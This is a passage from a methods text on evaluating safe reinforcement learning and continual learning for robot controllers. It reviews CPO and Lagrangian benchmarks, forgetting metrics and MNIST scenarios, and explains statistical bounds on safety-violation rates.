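J(current) is the expected cost of the current controller, *d* is the cost limit and γ is the discount factor. A is the extra cost expected from the new controller's action, compared with what the current controller would usually do in the same state. The average is over states that the current controller visits, so the estimate is reliable only if the new controller behaves similarly. CPO therefore also limits how much each update can change the controller.

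*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO, an algorithm with a guarantee that it nearly satisfies the constraints at every step, and demonstrated it on simulated robot locomotion. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has 18 benchmark tasks with a new random layout in every episode. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly on these tasks compared with Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward and increase the weight while that behavior exceeds the allowed limit. Joshua Achiam was first author on the CPO paper and also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so the researchers are unlikely to have misunderstood the algorithm.

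In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues gave all eight algorithms the same network design and training procedure, with two seeds per task and a target cost of zero. They compared CPO with TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm it extends, on goal tasks with nine robots and fixed hazards. CPO had the lower cost with seven of the robots. With a point robot, its cost was 3.24 and TRPO's was 7.46. With the four-legged Ant, its cost was 8.12 and TRPO's was 7.97, a difference that means little with two seeds. A Lagrangian version of TRPO had a lower cost than CPO with seven robots, but it often earned less reward. With the Ant, its reward was 35 and CPO's was 60. No algorithm reached the target cost of zero on any of these nine tasks.

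The Safety-Gymnasium results suggest that the type of task matters. CPO stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks with a speed limit but exceeded it on 12 of 20 navigation tasks. The Lagrangian version of TRPO also exceeded it on 12 navigation tasks, and the Lagrangian version of PPO on only 6, so whether CPO looks worse than Lagrangian methods depends on which of them researchers choose. It also depends on which implementation of CPO they use. Ji and colleagues compared three on ten tasks, and all three exceeded the cost limit on the four navigation tasks. On the six speed-limit tasks, their own implementation always stayed within the cost limit, but OpenAI's exceeded it on three.

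*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared a new algorithm with 11 others, including CPO, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. CPO stayed well within the limit on two speed-limit tasks, with costs of 19.6 for the Ant and 18.3 for a humanoid. Its cost on the Hopper was 28.1, which is over the limit by less than the margin of error of 3.5. It clearly exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs of 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3.

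Over these nine years, CPO has usually had a lower cost than unconstrained learning and has often kept to speed limits, but it has not stayed close to its constraints when navigating among randomly placed hazards. This does not contradict the 2017 guarantee, which rests on idealised assumptions. Ji and colleagues point out that the working program's approximations can occasionally cause bad updates. No rival has been best on every task either, and Tomilin and colleagues found the same with CRAX.

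### Finding where a method starts to fail

Researchers found the limits of CPO two years after its publication, when they tested it on Safety Gym. Designers of a new method can look for its limits before they publish. They start by listing the factors that could matter and deciding how to vary each one.

| Factor | What to change | What a failure may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle density | Number of obstacles in the same area | The filter cannot satisfy several constraints at once |
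| Speed | Top speed of the robot | The filter brakes too late |
| Delay | Age of the readings the filter receives | The filter needs up-to-date positions |
| Model error | Mass or friction in the simulator, with the filter's model unchanged | The filter needs exact equations |
| Start states | Position, direction and speed at the start | The controller has learned a single route |

Researchers should choose the levels of each factor before running any experiments and include one at which they expect the method to fail. If the method never fails, they learn only that its limit lies outside the tested range. They also need to decide whether to train a new controller for each level. Retraining tests whether the method can produce a good controller at that level, while reusing the old controller shows how much change that controller can tolerate.

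Researchers then vary one factor at a time and keep the others at their original values. With five factors at four levels each, this takes 16 conditions, including the original, while testing every combination would take 1,024. They should test every method on the same layouts and starting points. When they vary obstacle density, they need several random layouts for each number of obstacles. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of one awkward arrangement for an effect of crowding.

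Running a controller without a filter shows whether a change makes the task harder. Zhao and colleagues replaced GUARD's fixed hazards with "ghosts" that move slowly towards the robot. They report that the cost of TRPO, which has no filter, rose for every robot, but their table shows it falling from 7.46 to 6.83 for the point robot on the goal task.

Some failures appear only when two factors change together. Suppose a robot's safety filter keeps a 30 cm margin around obstacles to allow for delay. At 1 m/s, with sensor readings 0.1 seconds old, the robot travels 10 cm before the filter can react. Doubling either the speed or the delay increases this to 20 cm, which the margin still covers. Doubling both increases it to 40 cm, and the robot may hit an obstacle. Researchers should test every combination of levels for a few such pairs of factors.

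Researchers should then report where the method starts to fail. They need to define failure in advance, for example as a collision in more than 1% of evaluation episodes, and give the last level the method passed and the first it failed. More runs between those two levels will locate the limit more precisely. Researchers can also count how often the filter finds no action that satisfies all constraints. Ghosh and colleagues saw repeated "No Solution" messages but did not measure how often they occurred. Those counts might have shown which filters were close to their limits.

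### Varying the mass in the invented example

If its motors are no stronger, the heavier robot in task B needs twice the distance to stop. A robot that stops within 25 cm at its normal mass would need 50 cm at double the mass and 1 m at four times the mass.

The researchers could repeat task B at 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the normal mass. For each mass, they would start from the controllers they saved after task A, train them for 100,000 steps and run 100 evaluation episodes per seed. They would first tune G as thoroughly as F, both at double mass, and then keep the settings fixed. If they retuned F for every mass, they could not see over what range of masses one setting works. They would also run the robot without a filter.

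Suppose a method passes at a given mass if at most 1% of its evaluation episodes include a collision. Each outcome below would support a different claim.

| Outcome | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| F passes at every mass, and G fails from double mass upwards | On this course, F passed at up to four times the normal mass and G at up to 1.5 times |
| F passes up to double mass and fails from triple mass upwards, and G fails from double mass upwards | F can handle a somewhat heavier robot than G, but starts to fail between two and three times the normal mass |
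| F passes only at double mass | F works at the mass for which the researchers tuned it |
| F and G start to fail at the same mass | The test found no advantage for F with heavier robots |
| Every method passes at every mass, even without a filter | The course is too easy to compare filters |
| F passes at every mass but rarely gets the heaviest robots across | F keeps heavy robots from colliding but does not complete the task with them |

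The first outcome would be the best for F, but it would apply only to these obstacles and this top speed. The next test would vary mass and speed together, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At triple mass, the robot needs 75 cm to stop from 1 m/s, but almost 1.7 m from 1.5 m/s.

At the normal mass, task B is identical to task A, so this condition also tests whether the heavier robot causes the forgetting. If F's success on task A still fell as far as in the original study, the added mass could not be the cause, and the researchers would have to look for a fault in how F continues to train.

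## Choosing the sequence of tasks for continual learning

How much a method appears to forget depends on the tasks, their order, the information the method is given about them, and how researchers calculate forgetting. In the invented study, after the robot learned task B, its success on task A fell from 0.95 to 0.70 under Method F and from 0.80 to 0.72 under Method G. The smaller drop under Method G does not establish that G is the better continual learner.

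### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Researchers test the system on every task after each stage of training. Let a(i, j) be its score on task j after it has learned the first i of T tasks. The average final performance is

[a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T.

Forgetting is how far the score on a task has fallen from its highest point. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, average this loss over all tasks except the last, which the system has had no time to forget:

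forgetting = average over j < T of [highest a(t, j) − a(T, j)].

This measure is never negative, so it hides cases in which learning a later task improves an earlier one. Backward transfer reveals them. It is the average of a(T, j) − a(j, j) over the same tasks, so a positive value means improvement and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks help with a task the system has not trained on yet:

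forward transfer = average over j > 1 of [a(j − 1, j) − b(j)],

where b(j) is the score of an untrained system. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced both transfer measures in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017).

In the invented study, the robot can forget only task A. Forgetting is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 for F and 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 for G, a gap of 0.17. F's better start on A accounts for 0.15 of that gap, and G's slightly better finish accounts for 0.02. G forgot less mainly because it had learned less, and after both tasks the two methods are about equally good at A. Dividing by the first score still makes G look much better, with a loss of 10% against F's 26%, although G's robot crosses only slightly more often than F's. A controller that never learned A would have zero forgetting. Researchers should therefore report both scores as well as the difference.

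| Time of test | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | not recorded | not recorded |
| After learning A | F 0.95, G 0.80 | not recorded |
| After learning B | F 0.70, G 0.72 | not recorded |

Readers need the missing final success on B to calculate the average final performance and to tell whether G kept its skill at A by learning little about B. They also need the two missing earlier scores on B to calculate forward transfer. If the researchers saved their controllers, they can fill in the whole table without further training.

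Performance on old tasks sometimes drops sharply just after a switch to a new task and then recovers. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* calls this the "stability gap". Even a complete table of test results from the end of each task misses this drop, during which a robot could crash.

### Permuted and split MNIST

Researchers have tested many continual learning methods on two task sequences made from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Both sequences take little compute to run, and they show how much the choice of tasks affects the results.

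In permuted MNIST, a network first learns to recognise the ten digits in the ordinary images. The researchers then apply a random rearrangement of the pixels to every image. The results look like noise to a person, but a network can still learn to tell the digits apart because the pixels moved the same way in every image. The network trains on the rearranged images without access to the originals. Each further task uses a new rearrangement, and the sequence often has ten tasks. At the end, the researchers test the network on all versions.

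Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs and leaves the images unchanged. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, seeing only the current pair during each task. After the fifth task, the researchers test it on all ten digits.

### Telling the learner which task it faces

The same sequence of tasks can be easy or hard depending on what the network is told during the test. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three cases. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task it faces. In domain-incremental learning, it is not told and does not need to identify the task. In class-incremental learning, it is not told and must identify the task as well as solve it.

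They ran split MNIST in all three ways, with 20 seeds per method. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a form of regularisation that adds a penalty to the quantity the network minimises in training:

(λ/2) × sum over all weights of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight after an old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much that task depends on the weight, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Generative replay trains a second network to imitate old images and mixes the imitations into the new training data. Joint training keeps all the old data and serves as an upper limit.

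| Scenario | Question in split MNIST | No remedy | EWC | Generative replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This is a 0 or a 1. Which is it? | 87.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 59.2% | 64.0% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 20.0% | 90.8% | 97.9% |

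EWC looks almost perfect in the first row and useless in the last. A network that recognises 8 and 9 but labels every other digit as one of them would score about 20%.

The choice between permuted and split MNIST matters just as much. In the domain-incremental scenario, EWC scored 64.0% on split MNIST and 94.3% on permuted MNIST. But learning without forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep giving its old answers to the new images, did worse on permuted MNIST. In the task-incremental scenario, it scored 99.6% on split MNIST and 69.8% on permuted MNIST, where a network with no protection against forgetting scored 81.8%. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that it failed because the randomly rearranged images of different tasks have nothing in common.

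Controlling a robot whose mass changes is a domain-incremental scenario if the controller does not receive the mass as an input. If it does, the scenario is task-incremental and probably easier. The description of the invented study omits whether the controller received the mass, so readers cannot tell how hard the test was.

All three scenarios assume clear boundaries between tasks during training. Mitchell and colleagues give an example without such boundaries, in which a robot arm pushes a closed box with shifting contents. The arm has to push in line with the centre of mass, which can be anywhere in the box, so there is no natural list of tasks. Some forgetting may be useful there, because a controller that keeps every old response cannot improve on the loads it now handles most often. To test this in the invented study, the researchers could increase the robot's mass gradually instead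 of doubling it at once.

### Farquhar and Gal's objections

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that the usual experiments made some methods look better than they were. They recommended using more than two tasks, with later tasks resembling earlier ones and all tasks sharing the same outputs. They also said experiments should not give the network the task's identity during testing or allow unrestricted retraining on old tasks.

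Permuted MNIST fails the first requirement. Farquhar and Gal compare it to a Mars rover whose sensors have been randomly rewired. Each new rearrangement of the pixels produces images unlike any in the network's earlier training, so its predictions are uncertain. In most real applications, new situations resemble old ones closely enough that the network makes confident mistakes, so Permuted MNIST leaves out a common cause of forgetting.

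The most common version of split MNIST gives the network the pair of digits it must choose between. If a network that has just learned to recognise 7 now mistakes a 1 for a 7, it may still answer correctly when choosing only between 0 and 1, so the test does not detect the mistake. Farquhar and Gal add that anyone who knows the task in advance could usually train a separate network for each task and would not need continual learning.

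Farquhar and Gal tested this criticism by running split MNIST with and without the hint. Without it, EWC and a related method, variational continual learning, recognised only the most recent pair, while a replay method was nearly perfect. With the hint, all methods did well, so the usual version would not have shown the difference. Replacing the digits with images of clothing made the task harder but left the ranking unchanged, which supports their view that the design of the experiment matters more than the difficulty of the images. The replay method was their own, but van de Ven and Tolias found the same pattern with other replay methods.

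Farquhar and Gal recommend split MNIST without the hint as a toy baseline. They accept that some applications do not need all five requirements, but want researchers to state which ones they leave out. The invented study meets the first two, since the obstacles and motors are the same in both tasks. But it has only two tasks, and a method that works after one change of mass may fail after several. A better study would use four or five masses and present them in more than one order.

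### Simple baselines

Continual learning methods also looked good because the usual baseline was weak. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared well-known methods on split MNIST with networks that had no special protection against forgetting. In the task-incremental scenario, an unprotected network scored 93.5% with Adam, the usual rule for adjusting the weights. It scored 98.1% with Adagrad, an older rule that takes smaller steps for weights that have already changed a lot. EWC scored 97.7%, so choosing a different standard rule helped as much as adding EWC.

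Hsu and colleagues also tried the simplest form of replay. They stored about 1,100 randomly chosen old images and filled half of every training batch with them. The images took up as much memory as a version of EWC needs for its records. In the class-incremental scenario, this network scored 90.8%, close to the 91.2% of generative replay. Storing the images less precisely let them fit 4,400 into the same space and raised the score to 95.6%, above every specialised method they tested. Storing real data is sometimes impossible, for example when privacy rules forbid it.

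*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) introduced a method that stores a balanced selection of examples as the data arrive and does no training until it is tested, when it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples. It never learns tasks in sequence, so it cannot forget them in the usual sense, but it matched or beat many published methods on the tests designed for those methods. A high score on those tests therefore did not show that a method could learn continually.

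These results show that researchers should include a carefully trained ordinary network and a simple replay method in their comparisons. All the results come from image classification, so they do not show how well simple baselines work for robots.

### Changing how much of the network learns

Rankings can also change when the tasks and the scenario stay the same. Iordache and colleagues varied how much of ResNet-18, an image network with eight main blocks, could learn. They trained either the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. They tested five methods, including EWC and learning without forgetting, on four datasets of small grey images and on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs. They used 11 task orders for each dataset and always gave the network the identity of the current task.

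The five methods were ranked by average final accuracy, and the rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on all ten pairs of methods and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average τ was lowest on Fashion-MNIST, at 0.49, which means that about a quarter of the pairs changed order when a different part of the network learned. It was highest on KMNIST, at 0.79, where about one pair in ten changed order. The rankings differed most between networks in which very little could learn and networks in which everything could.

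Some of these changes may have other causes. The average accuracies sometimes differed only slightly, so chance could have reversed the order of two methods. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and the same trainable blocks would show how often this happens. Iordache and colleagues note that they did not tune the methods separately for each condition, so a method may have ranked lower because its settings no longer suited it. The frozen blocks also had random weights, while engineers who freeze part of a network usually train it first. The results are good evidence that a ranking from one configuration may not hold for another, but they do not show how often rankings would change in practice.

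For one method on Fashion-MNIST, they also measured how strongly the training data pushed on the weights. Both this push and forgetting increased with the number of trainable blocks. Most of the other methods showed a similar pattern. A comparison of Methods F and G should therefore use controllers with equally large trainable parts. Otherwise, the difference in forgetting may have nothing to do with the filters.

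### Testing safety and forgetting together

Tasks for testing safe continual learning must be hard enough to cause forgetting but easy enough for the methods to learn. Coursey and colleagues first tried an existing sequence of ten robot-arm tasks, but the type of algorithm they wanted to study could not reliably solve most of them, even without a safety constraint. So they chose three tasks that other researchers had already solved: closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer. In all three, the arm has to push something forward, so skills can transfer from one to the next. The arm trains on each task for two million steps and then goes through the sequence again. The safety measure is the tilt, in degrees, of a coffee mug that stands in the arm's way.

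The half-cheetah and the ant-like robot each go through eight phases of a million steps. They start intact, lose their back legs, recover them, and later lose their front legs, meeting every condition at least twice. Repeating conditions breaks Farquhar and Gal's rule against retraining on old tasks, but a rover would also learn again when it returned to terrain it had already crossed. Farquhar and Gal found that repeating the tasks did not hide the weakness of methods like EWC.

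Coursey and colleagues ran eight methods with five seeds each. PPO has no protection against danger or forgetting. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID limit cost. PPO-Lag is a Lagrangian method, and CPPO-PID is a version of it that adjusts the penalty for cost more quickly. PPO+EWC and experience replay are meant to reduce forgetting. The two new methods, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, are meant to limit cost and reduce forgetting. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and also uses the EWC penalty. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but protects weights less if they were important for behaviour that incurred cost.

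The researchers used three measures:

- Final reward is the average over the last 20 episodes of each task. For the robot arm, they used the success rate instead.
- Total cost is all the cost from training on a task, divided by the number of visits to it. It therefore includes violations during learning. The definition leaves open whether the entries in this sum are steps or episodes, so readers cannot convert it into a violation rate.
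- Forgetting is the reward at the end of one visit to a task minus the reward at the start of the next. Dividing it by the reward gained through training gives normalised forgetting.

The results for the half-cheetah, with standard deviations, were:

| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 ± 559.2 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 ± 2,759.2 |
| CPO | 1,536.3 ± 120.1 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
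| PPO-Lag | 1,553.5 ± 335.1 | 0.284 | 830.6 ± 453.3 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,487.8 ± 330.2 | 0.242 | 576.5 ± 280.5 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |
| Experience replay | 504.9 ± 294.7 | 0.173 | 666.7 ± 1,181.9 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 ± 240.6 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067.1 ± 610.0 | 0.221 | 6,293.5 ± 3,416.7 |

Experience replay ran out of memory on the other two robots. The averages for the remaining methods were:

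| Method | Ant: reward | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
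| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 |

### Low cost and low reward

Experience replay had the least forgetting on the half-cheetah and less than a tenth of PPO's cost, but it earned only a quarter of PPO's reward. The robot earns reward by running fast and incurs cost only above a speed limit, so a robot that never learns to run well has little opportunity to break the constraint. Coursey and colleagues give this explanation and suggest that replaying old data prevented PPO from learning the current task, although simple replay had worked well on digits.

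The robot arm results have the same problem. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost but completed only 1% of its tasks. Its success rate hardly changed between visits, yet its normalised forgetting was −0.618, which looks like a large improvement on old tasks. The method had learned almost nothing, so the calculation divided one tiny number by another.

### Comparing Safe EWC with CPO

Safe EWC had the lowest average cost on the half-cheetah, 393.1 against CPO's 495.5. The difference of about 102 is small compared with Safe EWC's standard deviation of 452.4, and five seeds are too few to show that it is real. The costs for each condition are more informative:

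| Method | Intact | Front leg missing | Back leg missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 832 ± 89 | 39 ± 39 | 615 ± 201 |
| Safe EWC | 433 ± 138 | 359 ± 613 | 387 ± 607 |

On the intact robot, Safe EWC had a clearly lower cost than CPO and earned more reward. When the front leg was missing, CPO had the lower average cost. Safe EWC's standard deviations for the damaged robot are much larger than its averages. Since costs cannot be negative, a single run must have caused more than half of the total in each of these conditions. With five other seeds, Safe EWC's average could easily have been higher or lower than CPO's.

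Readers also need to know what the ± measures. Coursey and colleagues describe it as the standard deviation across seeds and tasks, which would mix luck in training with differences between conditions. For the half-cheetah, however, 452.4 is the average of the three standard deviations across seeds. For the arm, the published spread does mix the two. PPO always pushed the button but closed the drawer only 77% of the time, and this difference between tasks widens the spread, making its results look less reliable.

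Safe EWC's advantage in cost is more convincing on the ant-like robot. Its cost there was the lowest in every condition, and overall it was less than half that of any of the three methods that limit cost, with about the same reward. But the comparison is partly between two different goals, because those three methods had a cost limit of 25 and weren't rewarded for going far below it, while Safe EWC loses reward for every violation.

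### Which part of Safe EWC helps

Adding EWC to PPO left normalised forgetting on the half-cheetah at 0.242. Forgetting fell to 0.180 only when the researchers also subtracted cost from the reward, so this penalty alone may explain the improvement. To find out, they would have to test PPO with the penalty and without EWC, which they did not do.

Another version of Safe EWC moves the penalty from the reward to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The paper reports that cost rose to 6,422.6 and suggests that the penalty was too weak there. But this version's reward, forgetting, cost and standard deviations are identical to those of PPO+EWC to the last digit, so the penalty may have had no effect at all. This would happen if the program added the cost to the loss as a number that did not depend on the network's weights.

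### What Coursey and colleagues conclude

Coursey and colleagues offer Safe EWC as a simple baseline that may reduce task success, not as a solution to the problem. Their general finding, that existing methods fail to combine safety with remembering, has better support than any exact ranking of the methods. On the arm, for example, no method combined a high success rate with a low safety cost.

Coursey and colleagues also found that changing the task can make a robot less safe even if the safety rule stays the same. CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm moved from the tap to the button, and again on the second visit. Safe EWC avoided these increases but completed only 14% of its tasks. They recommend that future methods protect safe behaviour directly instead of relying on what the controller retains about reward.

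The study covers only a few algorithms, all of which learn from data produced by the current controller. The researchers also leave open whether continual learning methods are always necessary. CPPO-PID has no special protection against forgetting, but it forgot much less than CPO on the half-cheetah. They suggest that continuing to train an ordinary safe method may be enough if conditions change gradually.

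## Counting safety violations and bounding their rate

A violation rate is the share of steps, episodes or training runs in which a system breaks a safety constraint. Readers need to know which unit the researchers used, because the same collisions can produce a low rate per step but a high rate per episode.

### Steps, episodes and training runs

In the invented study, Method F's violation rate in training is 0.8% of episodes. If each collision lasted a single step, the rate is 0.004% of the one million steps that the five seeds trained for in total. The share of training runs with a collision could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, because the researchers did not report how many of the five seeds had collisions.

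A rate per step is useful when harm builds up over time, as when a motor overheats. A rate per episode suits a user who wants to know how often a crossing goes wrong, but longer episodes give the robot more chances to collide. An engineer who plans to train a new controller needs the rate per training run. None of these rates includes a collision that begins and ends between two recorded positions.

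If the constraint is a cost budget, the size of the budget decides what counts as a violation. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained controllers with a cost limit of 25 per episode but tested them with a budget of 100. An episode failed if the robot went over the budget or did not complete its task. For one controller, which steers a point robot to a goal under small disturbances, the average upper bound on the failure rate was 3.3%. It would have been 19.9% with a budget of 50 and 47.5% with the original limit of 25.

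### Mean cost and frequent breaches

Many episodes can exceed a budget even if the mean cost is far below it. When GS and colleagues added random errors to the same robot's observations, its mean cost was 39.67 against a budget of 100, but 15% of episodes went over. The mean rules out only rates above about 40%, because if more than 39.67% of episodes had cost over 100, the mean would have exceeded 39.67 even if the rest had zero cost.

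A method can also have a lower mean cost than another but exceed its budget more often. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that adapt to a new task without changing their weights, using a record of their earlier episodes on that task. The baseline, Safe AD, learns to imitate recorded examples of a teacher searching for a task's hidden goal or speed limit. The new method, A-Lag, also makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and it strengthens this penalty after every episode that exceeds the budget. On the half-cheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD (3.59 versus 3.70) but exceeded its budget in more episodes (15.8% versus 12.3%).

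### How often and by how much

Kwon and colleagues therefore report the violation rate together with the excess cost, which is the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget. Episodes within the budget count as zero, so

excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot of the violating episodes.

Each test used a different randomly drawn budget. On both tasks below, the robot incurs cost when it runs faster than a hidden speed limit. The overshoot is the excess cost divided by the violation rate.

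| Task and method | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 5.55 | 0.356 | 6.1 | 2.17 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 4.08 | 0.184 | 12.1 | 2.23 |
| Ant, A-Lag without its penalty | 3.54 | 0.210 | 7.4 | 1.56 |
| Half-cheetah, Safe AD | 3.70 | 0.123 | 20.0 | 2.46 |
| Half-cheetah, A-Lag | 3.59 | 0.158 | 12.6 | 1.99 |

On the Ant, A-Lag went over its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about twice as much each time, so the overall excess was nearly the same. A-Lag is the better choice here if a single breach can ruin the robot, but the two are about equal if damage grows in proportion to the excess.

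On the Ant, the penalty lowered the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised the average overshoot from 7.4 to 12.1. Most of A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD in violation rate existed without the penalty, although the two controllers then have the same training objective. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can come from variation in training, and they used only three seeds.

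Rate and severity can differ much more than this. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) simulated a vehicle that has to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. CPO was safe in 64.2% of episodes and a Lagrangian method in 30.0%. But CPO's largest violation was 76.94 m, compared with 1.03 m for the Lagrangian method.

### Zero violations

A study with no violations cannot prove that the violation rate is zero, but it can put an upper limit on it. Suppose every episode has the same probability *p* of a violation, whatever happened in the others. The probability of *n* episodes without any violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

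(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true violation rate is higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* episodes is less than 5%. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. For about 30 or more episodes, the approximation is off by at most half a percentage point.

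F's 500 collision-free evaluation episodes give an upper bound of 0.6% on the collision rate. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the data do not rule out a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 crossings a day would have about six collisions daily.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a bound at or above the true failure rate. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) checked this in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, using a simulated Ant that fails if its body leaves a certain height range. They computed an 80% bound from 100 runs and repeated this 1,000 times with new runs. As the theory predicts, the bound was at or above the true failure rate at least 80% of the time, and some individual bounds were too low.

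Researchers can also turn the formula around to find how many episodes they need. The last column applies if they observe one violation.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Episodes needed with no violation | Episodes needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Rate below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Each tenfold reduction in the bound on the violation rate takes about ten times as many episodes. At 20 seconds per crossing, 29,956 episodes would take a real robot about a week of continuous running. At the simulation speeds that Yuan and colleagues measured, the same test would take 8 to 17 hours.

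The same calculation applies to severity. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of all episodes have a cost no higher than the largest observed in 299 episodes. This bound gives little information about the worst 1%. Vincent and colleagues point out that no amount of data can put an upper bound on the average cost of those episodes unless researchers know a limit on extreme costs in advance.

All these numbers hold only if researchers choose the number of episodes beforehand. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) warns against testing until enough results are favourable. Suppose a controller's true violation rate is 1%. A batch of 299 episodes has a 5% chance of containing no violations, but a researcher who starts again after every failed batch has a 40% chance of getting a batch without violations within ten attempts.

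### Bounds for other counts

The Clopper-Pearson method extends this reasoning to any number of violations. For *k* violations in *n* episodes, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer violations would have a probability of 5%:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* episodes out of *n*. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ is left. For Method G's six violations in 500 episodes, the upper bound is 2.4%. To get a lower limit as well, researchers divide the 5% between the two ends, which gives an interval from 0.44% to 2.59% for G.

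Wilson's interval uses an approximation instead. It contains every *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate k/n, with the standard error computed from *p* itself:

|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For G, the interval runs from 0.55% to 2.59%. The simpler Wald interval uses a standard error computed from the observed rate. F had no violations in 500 episodes, so its Wald interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. GS and colleagues reject Wald intervals for safety claims because they are unreliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

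Wilson's interval avoids that absurd result, but it does not guarantee its stated confidence. Its one-sided 95% upper bound for F would be 0.54%, compared with 0.60% for the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. If the true rate were 0.55%, 500 episodes would contain no violations 6.3% of the time, so Wilson's bound would fall below the true rate more than 5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound never does so more than 5% of the time, which makes it the better choice for a safety claim.

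Clopper-Pearson is usually more cautious than necessary. Vincent and colleagues (2024) call it loose and recommend a bound with exactly the stated confidence. This bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before calculating the limit. For F's 500 clean episodes, the upper bound on the violation rate could then be anything from 0 to 0.60%, and in one case in twenty it would be 0. Two laboratories with identical data could publish different bounds, so most readers will probably find the Clopper-Pearson bound easier to accept.

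### Episodes from the same training run

F's bound of 0.6% applies to the average violation rate of the five studied controllers, and it assumes that the 500 evaluation episodes are independent draws from them. A user who installs one of the controllers has only 100 episodes of evidence about it, which gives a bound of 3%.

An engineer who trains a new controller with Method F will get one that nobody has tested. The evidence about new controllers consists of five training runs, none of which produced a controller with a violation in its 100 evaluation episodes. For the chance that a new run does produce one, the upper bound is

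1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%.

More evaluation episodes per seed would make the test of each controller stricter, but they would not lower the 45% bound. Lowering it below 5% would require 59 training runs, none producing such a controller, and lowering it below 1% would require 299.

The smaller bound can be very misleading for a new controller. Suppose one training run in five produces a controller that collides in 5% of its episodes, and the others never collide. The average violation rate over many training runs is then 1%. But in about 33% of five-seed studies, all five controllers will be ones that never collide, so all 500 episodes will be free of violations. A researcher who concludes from those episodes that the method's rate is below 0.6% would be wrong. This error would occur in about a third of studies, although the bound is meant to be wrong in at most 5%.

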